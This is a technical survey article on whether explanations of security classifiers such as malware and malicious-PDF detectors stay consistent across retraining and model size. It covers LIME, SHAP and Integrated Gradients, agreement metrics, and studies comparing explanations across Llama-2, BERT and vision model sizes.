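# Scale-independent explainability for AI security systems

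## What a scale-independent explanation is and how to test for one

An AI system has scale-independent explainability if its explanation of a decision stays the same when its developers retrain it on more data or replace it with a larger or smaller model. The property only makes sense where the decision and its real grounds also stay the same. It matters for security models, which are trained models that output security decisions such as "this file is malicious" or "this alert needs investigation", because organisations update these models and people act on their output. The research literature has no standard definition or benchmark for the property, but it contains most of what is needed to develop both.

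Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods for security, trained a three-layer neural network to detect malicious PDF files. It uses 135 features of each file, including counts of JavaScript objects, and is 99.6% accurate. Suppose a company deploys such a detector, later retrains it on ten times the data volume (the number of training examples), and then replaces it with a network of much larger model size (the number of parameters). All three versions label the same invoice malicious. The first version's explanation lists embedded JavaScript and an action that runs when the file opens, while the third's lists the creation date and the number of fonts.

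An analyst who closed an incident based on the first explanation may not know whether that explanation was wrong, the new one is wrong, or the larger model reaches the old verdict by another route. Auditors have the same problem with written records. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a separate review that classifies 74 security studies, reports that analysts in security operations centres use explanations to justify model decisions under their contracts, and that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it links to the case. A justification that changes with every upgrade is hard to defend in either setting. Little is known about how analysts react to such changes, as the review found user studies in only 14% of cases.

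A model's explanations should stay the same only when its grounds for its verdicts stay the same. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Its explanations pointed to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, nearly always under the "atheism" label. If the classifier were retrained so that it no longer relied on this accidental correlation, its explanations should change. A malware detector's explanations should also change if retraining on new kinds of attack gives it new grounds for its verdicts.

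### Feature attribution and three ways to compute it

Explanations of security models often use feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a large class of these methods as additive, meaning that a base value plus the contributions of all the features equals the model's output, at least approximately. For example, a hypothetical detector computes a weighted sum of three features, subtracts 1.5, and labels a file malicious when the result is above zero.

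| Feature | Weight | Average file | This file | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript objects | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Automatic actions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pages | −0.05 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |

Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value in this file and its value in the average file. The average file scores −1 and this file scores 3, and the three contributions add up to the difference of 4. JavaScript is the main reason for the difference.

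If the tenfold larger training set in this example averages two JavaScript objects per file instead of one, the contribution of JavaScript drops from 2.4 to 1.8, even though the weights are unchanged. Anyone comparing two versions of a detector has to use the same reference file for both, or part of the measured change will come from the reference.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the detector as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, queries the detector on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and the user sets the maximum number of them, K. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same file can give different explanations. The running time depends on the number of copies and the time per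 query, so it increases with a larger model but not with a larger training set. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop of the time, while explaining a prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

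$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears, and averages that change over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the rule in the table. For most other models, an exact calculation is infeasible (135 features have about 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> subsets), so practical versions approximate it.

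SHAP is based partly on a property that Lundberg and Lee call consistency. If a feature adds at least as much to the output in a second model as in the first, whatever the other features are, its score must not be lower in the second. Applied in both directions, consistency means that a feature must have the same score in two detectors if it adds the same amount in every combination of other features. This is a modest guarantee of scale independence, but a retrained detector will rarely match its predecessor in every combination, even when the two agree on the file in question.

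Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, summing the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

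The scores add up to the difference in output between $x$ and $x'$. They match the contributions in the table exactly when the average file is the reference. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions, however different their internals. Integrated Gradients satisfies this requirement, so a larger network that computed exactly the same function as a smaller one would get the same explanations. Real upgrades do not preserve the function exactly, and two detectors that agree on 99% of files can still have quite different gradients between the reference and a given file. The original paper also made claims about the method's uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated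 Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to those claims, but this dispute does not affect implementation invariance.

The three methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two quantities, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in the score to the first quantity, because it is the smaller one along the entire path. Shapley values attribute half to each, because neither quantity raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. A test across scales therefore has to use the same method and settings throughout.

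### The definition and the test

Let $f(s,n)$ be a model of size $s$ trained on $n$ examples, and let $E(f,x)$ be the explanation of its decision on input $x$. Take a second model $f(s',n')$, and let $A$ be the set of test inputs on which both models make the same decision. Cross-scale agreement is the average similarity of the two explanations over that set:

$$C = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \mathrm{sim}\bigl(E(f(s,n),x),\; E(f(s',n'),x)\bigr).$$

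$C$ means little without a comparison. Training depends partly on chance, since a random seed determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. The retraining baseline $R$ is the same average as $C$, but computed for two models that have the same size and data volume and differ only in their seeds. An explanation method passes the test for a given change of scale if $C$ is at least $R$ minus a tolerance chosen in advance. Because $R$ may differ between small and large models, a careful tester measures it at both scales and uses a value between the two, such as their average.

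A test for scale independence can't demand perfect agreement, because retraining alone can destroy it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features correlate, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning it orders every pair. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run will rely more on the first and another more on the second. A faithful ranking must then change between runs, but a stable ranking can't change and a complete one can't declare a tie. Of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability, and the order of two interchangeable features reversed in up to half of the comparisons.

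These results concern overall rankings of features in models outside security. The theorem does not automatically carry over to explanations of single decisions, though the mechanism plausibly does. For example, the PDF detector has separate features named count_js and count_javascript, which probably rise and fall together, and two equally good detectors could each rely on a different one. The instability may be worse in security data, because attacks are often rare. In a synthetic experiment by Caraker and colleagues, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as common as the other. Their remedy is to average attributions over 25 or more retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. Merging such features into one group before any comparison is a precaution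 that takes less computation.

The restriction to shared decisions has a precedent in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, a study of text classifiers by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), again outside security. They fine-tuned 200 models that differed only in seed, kept a subset with statistically indistinguishable accuracy, and compared explanations only on texts to which every remaining model gave the same label. In one task, the two classes differed by a single word, "John" or "James", and the explanations agreed almost perfectly. In a variant, "John" marked one class and the other had a random word in its place. Agreement for that second class fell to about 0.7.

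That second result suggests a possible problem for malware detection. A "benign" verdict often rests on the absence of anything suspicious, so a method that scores only what is present can explain little of it. The baseline may therefore be much lower for benign files than for malicious ones, and a single average over both would hide the difference.

The restriction also has a drawback. Files on which two detectors agree are probably the easier ones, so a tester should report what share of the files the comparison left out. A low $C$ may mean that the explanation method is fragile, or that the larger model uses other grounds for the same verdict. Cases with planted grounds, like the "John" sentences, help to separate the two, because the tester knows what any accurate model must be using.

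### Measuring agreement

Top-k Jaccard similarity is one of two similarity measures that recur in this research. It takes the k highest-scoring features from each explanation and divides the number of features the two lists share by the number of distinct features across both lists. For example, two top-3 lists with one feature in common contain five distinct features, so their similarity is 1/5. If they have two features in common, they contain four distinct features, and their similarity is 2/4. Scores range from 0 for lists with no features in common to 1 for identical lists.

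Bhusal and colleagues published top-10 feature lists for their PDF detector, using different explanation methods on the same model. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, list the same ten features, so their similarity is 1. Integrated Gradients shares six features with SHAP (6/14, or 0.43) and only one with LIME (1/19, or 0.05). Changing the explanation method partway through a comparison could therefore obscure any effect of scale.

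Spearman rank correlation compares the whole order of the features instead of the top. Where there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. If two explanations of a four-feature model agree except that the first and second features trade places, the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A full reversal gives −1.

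Jaccard similarity and Spearman correlation mislead in different ways, so it is safer to report both. Chance overlap affects Jaccard similarity. Two random top-3 lists score about 0.20 on average when the model has ten features and about 0.01 when it has 135, so a score of 0.20 is no better than chance in the first case but far above it in the second. With Spearman correlation, a long tail of unimportant features can hide changes in the few that an analyst reads. In a model with 135 features, swapping ranks 1 to 3 with ranks 4 to 6 leaves the correlation at 0.9999, while the top-3 Jaccard similarity is zero.

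As a toy example, suppose the old and new detectors agree on three files, and the top-3 similarities of their explanations are 1/5, 2/4 and 1, an average of 0.57. Two copies of the old detector trained with different seeds score 2/4, 2/4 and 1 on the same files, an average of 0.67, and two copies of the new one also average 0.67. The gap of 0.10 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the explanation method fails. A real test would need far more than three files to tell this gap from noise. The comparison matters in practice because explanations from small and large versions of one language model have shown low agreement.

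### Five working requirements

Agreement across scales is one of several requirements for an explanation. The list below collects criteria from published work, but it is not an established standard. Paredes, Teze and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* that AI researchers have no consensus even on what makes an explanation useful.

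1. The explanations use a common vocabulary across models. If the old detector reads 135 counted features and its successor reads raw bytes, their attributions have no terms in common. Ribeiro and colleagues deal with this by separating the model's own inputs from an "interpretable representation", such as the presence or absence of a word, which can stay fixed while the model changes.

2. The method is repeatable: run twice on the same fixed model and the same input, it returns the same explanation. Many papers call this stability. Without it, a tester cannot tell a change of model from noise in the explainer.

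3. Cross-scale agreement is as high as the retraining baseline. Bhusal and colleagues list eight quantitative criteria for security explanations, and none of them compares two trained models, so this requirement has to come from the work on random seeds.

4. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used and changes when the grounds change. One common check modifies the features with high scores and observes whether the model's confidence drops accordingly. Averaged over the security models of Bhusal and colleagues, the correlation between score and drop was 0.78 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP.

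5. Length and cost stay usable as models grow. An attribution over thousands of inputs is no use to an analyst with a queue of alerts, which is the reason for LIME's cap on the number of features. Low overhead and efficiency also appear in an older list of criteria that Paredes and colleagues took as their starting point.

Paredes and colleagues add a criterion that conflicts with the third requirement. They want security explanations to take account of time, because attackers change tactics and an explanation may soon be out of date. Applying the third requirement only where the grounds have not changed removes the conflict, but then everything depends on the fourth requirement.

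### Why agreement is worthless without faithfulness

An explanation method that ignores the model and always returns the same three features, such as JavaScript, automatic actions and page count, would meet four of the five requirements but explain nothing. It is perfectly repeatable, and its top-3 Jaccard similarity is 1 between any two models of any size, as is its retraining baseline. Its output is short, needs almost no computation and always uses the same vocabulary. Caraker and colleagues note that a method can avoid the limits of their theorem in the same way. If it gives every feature an equal score, it is perfectly stable because it no longer has to be faithful to the model.

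Milder forms of such a method exist. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares which words different attribution methods rank highest when explaining text classifiers, using ten models fine-tuned with different seeds. The methods gave different results for the same model and seed, so at least some of them are biased toward certain kinds of word or positions in the text in ways that do not come from the model. This evidence comes from outside security. Such a bias would raise both cross-scale agreement and the retraining baseline, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

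A better control is to replace the detector's trained weights with random numbers. This removes what the detector learned, so its explanations should change beyond recognition. Bhusal and colleagues include this check among their criteria and cite earlier findings that the output of some explanation methods hardly changes under it. High agreement across scales is weak evidence if a method's explanations also agree closely between a trained detector and a randomized one.

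Passing that control does not show how faithful an explanation is, and the accepted measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three of them. Infidelity is the squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output changes under small alterations to the input. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only the top features are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when they are removed. In the paper's example, a model with four features has an output of 20, and resetting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated using the top two features.

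| Attribution scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The three measures give three different winners. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the measures is simply mistaken, because an attribution can be read as several different claims about a model, and each measure tests a different one. Their case study is credit refusals, but a malware analyst faces the same choice. An analyst who wants to turn the listed features into a detection rule needs them to be enough for the verdict, which is what sufficiency measures. If the analyst instead plans to strip the listed elements from a file and release the rest, the verdict must no longer hold without them, which is what comprehensiveness measures. Anyone testing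 for scale independence has to choose one of these claims beforehand and apply the same measure to the small model and the large one.

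## Explaining the same decision twice with one fixed detector

To be scale-independent, an explanation method must at least be repeatable. If it gives different explanations for the same decision on one fixed model, there is no consistent explanation that could also hold for a larger model.

Testers have to measure repeatability separately, because a method that isn't repeatable can still pass the comparison with the retraining baseline. Suppose a method picked ten features at random on every run. Its explanations of a small and a large PDF detector would hardly overlap, but neither would its explanations of two retrained copies of the small one. Cross-scale agreement would equal the baseline, so the method would pass.

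### Six methods on four security systems

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, an early measurement on security models, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four published neural networks and applied six explanation methods to each. Integrated Gradients, Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internals. Gradients takes the model's gradients at the input itself, while LRP passes the output score back through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA query the network as a black box. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a weighted mix of several linear models where LIME fits one.

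Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods on six criteria: how quickly the verdict's score falls as the top features are removed, how few features an explanation singles out, whether every input gets a usable explanation, whether repeated runs agree, how long a run takes, and whether attackers can manipulate the result. To measure repeatability, they explained the same inputs in three runs and computed the share of top features that two runs had in common. They used the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD, whose inputs are far longer. This share is more lenient than Jaccard similarity. Two top-10 lists with five features in common score 0.5, but their Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

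| System | Task | Input | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of app properties | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDFs | 135 file features | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| DAMD | Android malware | Raw bytecode, up to about 520,000 instructions | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C/C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

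Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP scored 1.0 on all four systems, because they carry out a fixed sequence of calculations. No black-box method reached 0.5. On DAMD, two LIME lists of 50 instructions shared two instructions on average, and two SHAP lists shared fewer than one.

Repeatable methods were not always accurate. Integrated Gradients and LRP were repeatable and accurate, in that removing the features they picked weakened the verdict most. Gradients was just as repeatable, but its average accuracy over the four systems was slightly lower than LIME's.

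### Why black-box methods change their answer

The black-box methods give different results between runs because they alter copies of the input at random. In this study LIME and LEMNA made 500 copies per input, a tenth of the number in the LIME timings quoted earlier. For a long DAMD input, the regression has hundreds of thousands of unknown coefficients but only 500 observations, and many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. The number of features can't fully explain the variation, because LIME was slightly more repeatable on Drebin+, which has thousands of features, than on Mimicus+, which has 135.

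The copies also have to receive different verdicts, or the regression has nothing to learn from. Switching off a few features often makes a malicious app look benign, but it rarely makes a benign app look malicious. Only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data had at least 5% of their copies classified as malicious. For many of the rest, the methods returned empty or meaningless explanations, and in one example SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. This confirms, for security models, the earlier suspicion that benign verdicts are harder to explain than malicious ones.

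Repeatability can also change with the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which concerns business processes and not security, found that LIME became less repeatable as input records grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Repeatability also depends on the kind of query. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that LIME was perfectly repeatable in six settings, but its repeatability fell to an average of 0.575 when the altered copies had to be valid traffic. A tester should therefore measure repeatability on both the old and the new detector.

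### Five methods on Android malware

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports much higher figures for LIME and SHAP, also on security models. The study used five collections of Android malware, with between 1,260 and 9,133 malicious apps each, and 10,000 benign apps. The detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their inputs were 295 features, such as permissions and calls to system functions. The study tested LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which explain a verdict with scores, and Anchor and LORE, which use if-then rules.

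Fan and colleagues use "stability" to mean agreement between explanations across near-identical models, not repeatability on a fixed model. They trained forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations of the same app across them. They then repeated the comparison with four 100-tree forests that differed only in random seed, which is a retraining baseline in the sense used here. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, Anchor and LORE below 0.6, and LEMNA below 0.4. For one app, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app did not call the function for sending text messages, while its rule for the 100-tree forest required that it did.

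These scores can be compared with those of Warnecke and colleagues because the two studies' similarity measures are the same for lists of equal length. A comparison across models includes the explainer's noise as well as any difference between the models, so LIME must have been quite repeatable on these forests, unless the software reused the same random draws each time. The two studies differ in detector type, features and LIME implementation, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.48 has no single obvious cause. Fan and colleagues did find that LIME and SHAP were much less stable on neural networks than on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, so a published repeatability score for LIME is weak evidence of how repeatable it will be on another type of detector.

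Explanations varied far more between the five methods than between repeated runs of LIME or SHAP. For the same forest and the same app, the average similarity between methods stayed below 0.3. In one case, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence that an app was malicious, and SHAP counted it as evidence against.

### What Kernel SHAP samples

Kernel SHAP, the black-box version of SHAP, approximates the Shapley formula using a sample of coalitions, the sets $S$ of features treated as known, and a background sample of ordinary inputs. For each coalition, it combines the file's values for the features in $S$ with each background row's values for the other features, and averages the detector's output over the rows. A weighted linear regression on these averages gives the scores.

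With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions. *RelShap* (2026) describes how Kernel SHAP evaluates all of them when the budget allows and otherwise samples some at random. A budget of 1,024 coalitions covers all of them for ten features, but only 1.6% of the 65,536 coalitions for 16 features and practically none for the 135 features of a PDF detector. With 100 background rows, evaluating 1,024 coalitions takes about 100,000 detector calls per explanation. If a larger detector takes longer to answer each call, the same computing time covers fewer coalitions, so an upgrade may make the explanations noisier even if the reasons for the verdict stay the same.

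Better estimators reduce this burden but don't remove it. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for joint feature effects to the regression and is more accurate than Kernel SHAP, but it too is only guaranteed to reach the exact values as the number of samples approaches $2^d$. TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees, so it can't be used after an upgrade from trees to a neural network. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP on intrusion detectors with 39 features, and explaining 5,000 decisions took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost and 701 seconds for a random forest.

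### How much SHAP disagrees with itself

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the combined effect of this sampling on credit, income and medical data, but did not test security models. They ran Kernel SHAP five times per decision, each time with a new background set of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the three top features differed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The 49% came from Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records with ten features, where the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons.

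SHAP's explanations could change between runs even when the network was confident in its decision. The network rated one loan applicant a bad risk with a probability of 0.94, but two SHAP runs had no top-three features in common. Across five runs, loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

To find out where disagreement comes from, Hwang and colleagues varied one seed at a time, either retraining the model with the explainer fixed or redrawing the explainer's background set with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while redrawing the background caused more on the two with about 45,000 records. The study does not show that dataset size is the reason. But if larger training sets make retrained detectors more alike, noise from a small background set could hide that improvement in studies of data volume.

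Some measures, including the commonly used Euclidean distance, hide the disagreement altogether. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of scores. Suppose four features score 0.052, 0.050, 0.048 and 0.046 in one run, and the same values in reverse order in the next. The distance is only 0.009, although the ranking is reversed. Hwang and colleagues compared the distances they observed with the typical distance between two random divisions of a fixed amount of credit, which by their formula is at least 0.12 for ten features. At 100 background rows, the share of comparisons above that kind of threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model, so the explanations would have looked stable by this measure alone.

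Their test closest in size to a malware detector used heart data with 278 features. Even with every explanation limited to ten features, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons. These figures come from one medical dataset with 84 test patients, so they may not carry over to malware, but there is the same shortage of sampled coalitions when explaining detectors with 135 or 295 features.

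### Size and choice of the background data

Larger background sets make explanations more consistent. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew 100 background sets of each size to explain a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the scores for a patient's age from 153 to 11, roughly the drop expected in theory from a tenfold larger sample. Overall feature rankings also became more alike, and the most and least important features had steadier ranks than those in the middle. The computation needed for an explanation grows in proportion to the number of rows.

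Hwang and colleagues found the same tendency for single decisions, though not at every step. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with different top-3 features fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600. On the diabetes data, which has eight features, disagreement almost disappeared once the background contained the entire training set. On German Credit, which has 16 features, 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks still differed with the entire training set as background. Since the background could no longer vary, the random choice of coalitions probably caused these remaining differences.

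Replacing the random rows with cluster centres that summarise the data gives repeatable results with less computation. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, the runs then agreed closely with one another but often differed from an explanation based on all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 features differed in 89% of these explanations, compared with 6% for random rows. The summary makes SHAP more repeatable, but it also changes the baseline against which SHAP explains the decision.

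The choice of background can reverse the ranking of inputs. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 against a background of zeros, but about −4, −3, −2 and −1 against random values between 0 and 10, which average about 5. The least important input therefore becomes the most important.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) show in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that, for malware detectors, the rule for filling in missing features matters as much as the rows. One rule takes the missing values from unrelated files. This produces hybrids that match no real program, such as one program's header with another's byte statistics, and the detector has never learned to judge them. The alternative, conditional SHAP, uses only values that are plausible given the known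 features, but it can credit a feature that the detector ignores.

A hypothetical detector scores files using only their byte entropy, a measure of how random their contents look. Conditional SHAP is applied to two features, byte entropy and the number of text strings, which the detector ignores. It gives the string count half the difference between the average score of files with the same number of strings as the file being explained and the average score of all files. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.5, the string count receives +0.15. If a newer collection of comparison files gives averages of 0.3 and 0.5, it receives −0.10, even though the detector and the file being explained are the same.

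Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of features to a malware dataset. When they added one copy of each of 20 features, the originals' total credit fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06, while the detector's performance stayed the same. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it also attributes the result to which copies the trees use, which suggests that the trees were new. Part of the loss may therefore come from a change in the model. Either way, an upgrade that adds overlapping features can lower an old feature's rank even when the evidence in the file stays the same.

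### From one model to the next

Deterministic methods such as LRP avoid the sampling problem, but a perfect score on one model doesn't show that their explanations will agree across models. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training new networks with one, two and three hidden layers to imitate the predictions of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, which each have two. They then explained the originals and the imitations with LRP. The top-10 lists of an imitation and its original shared about 70% of their features for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. On Mimicus+, the PDF detector, LRP's agreement across models was only slightly higher than LIME's agreement between repeated runs on one model (45%). The experiment has no retraining baseline, so it can't separate the effect of changing the model's size from the effect of training a new network.

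## Explanations from small and large versions of the same language model

Companies often replace a large language model with a smaller one from the same family, because the smaller one is cheaper to run and nearly as accurate. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, tested whether explanations stay the same after this replacement. The models they tested classify ordinary text and images rather than security data.

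### Llama-2 at three sizes

Meta's Llama-2 language model comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained each from scratch on the same two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the smaller ones are not cut-down copies of the largest. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned all three on two tasks. In natural language inference, the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. In paraphrase identification, it labels two questions as having the same meaning or different meanings.

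The table compares the three words that LIME or SHAP scored highest for each test input at two model sizes. It gives the Jaccard similarity between the two lists, averaged over the test sets.

| Models compared | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
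| 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |

The LIME scores are close to 0.2, the score that a single shared word would give. Agreement also stayed low with lists of one to five words.

Rai and colleagues conclude that smaller and larger models base their predictions on different words, and that a company can't assume a smaller model's explanations will match the ones the company has already checked. The advice holds whatever caused the low scores, but the claim about what the models use needs more evidence. For example, the SHAP scores don't follow the differences in size. The 70B model has over five times as many parameters as the 13B model, which has less than twice as many as the 7B model, yet the 70B and 13B models agree more than the 13B and 7B models do. The study has only one fine-tuned copy of each size, so an unusual training run of the 7B model could produce this pattern.

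The models' stated confidence in their verdicts also changed with size. When prompted for a percentage, the 7B and 13B models gave about 99% on average on both tasks, although their accuracy was between 85% and 89%. The 70B model gave 90% and 94%, close to its accuracy of 91% and 92%.

### How much agreement chance would produce

The inputs average about 25 tokens. Treating these as 25 words, there are 2,300 possible top-3 lists. Compared with any given list, 1,540 of them share no words, 693 share one, 66 share two and one shares all three. The expected similarity of two random lists is therefore

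$$\frac{693 \times 0.2 + 66 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{2300} \approx 0.075.$$

The LIME scores are 2.3 to 2.7 times this level, and the SHAP scores are 3.5 to 7.7 times. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because it rises steeply for short inputs. It is 0.13 for 15 words and 0.05 for 35, so an even mix of inputs of these two lengths averages 0.09.

An explanation method is also unlikely to pick every word equally often. Suppose it never picks words like "a" and "the", leaving 11 candidates out of 25. Two random lists drawn from those 11 would score 0.18 on average, about the same as the LIME scores. LIME's agreement could therefore arise simply because both lists avoid the same kinds of words. The highest SHAP score, 0.574, is much harder to explain this way, because both lists would have to come from a pool of only four or five words.

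### The choice of explanation method

Rai and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT, an older family of much smaller language models. The table compares BERT-Base with four smaller versions, from largest to smallest.

| Compared with BERT-Base | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| BERT-Medium | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
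| BERT-Mini | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| BERT-Tiny | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

In seven of the eight BERT comparisons, the small and large versions agree more under LIME than under SHAP, whereas SHAP gave more agreement in every Llama-2 comparison. The effect of size also depends on the task. Of the smaller versions, BERT-Tiny's SHAP explanations agree most with BERT-Base's on inference but least on paraphrase, where agreement is at about the level of chance.

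They also tested three sizes of vision transformer, image classifiers that split each picture into 196 patches. They compared the models' top ten patches using Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, the lowest of the three families. Chance agreement is also lower, at about 0.027, because ten patches are only 5% of an image, while three words are 12% of a 25-word text. The best vision score is about 7.5 times chance, nearly the same multiple as the best Llama-2 score, although it is much further from full agreement. Exact matching is also a harsh test for images, because two explanations that highlight adjacent patches of the same object score zero.

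The reversal between LIME and SHAP fits a broader argument by Elangovan and Ting (2026) in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image networks of similar size to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays, and compared each network's explanations before and after the last phase of fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images (72.5%) that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that changed predictions would not affect the comparison. Agreement between two explanations is the area shared by their highlighted regions divided by the regions' combined area.

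| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients, but InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability must name the explanation method. The experiment has no retraining baseline and does not vary model size. Still, together with the results for BERT and Llama-2, it suggests that a finding of scale independence for one method and model family shouldn't be extended to another.

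### Other causes of low agreement

Rai and colleagues did not measure a retraining baseline. They ran the explanation tests three times and found almost no variance, but they used the same fine-tuned models each time. An average over thousands of inputs also barely changes when individual explanations change. If the scores for single inputs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 10,000 inputs would typically vary by only 0.002.

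Noise in LIME could therefore account for part of the disagreement. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports that agreement between repeated LIME runs on unchanged detectors was only 0.136, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while SHAP was deterministic on two of the three detectors. Warnecke and colleagues found a 45% overlap between LIME runs on a detector of vulnerable code, which is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.29. Llama-2's LIME scores were not much lower, at about 0.19. LIME must have been more repeatable on BERT, because its lists for two different BERT models scored up to 0.56.

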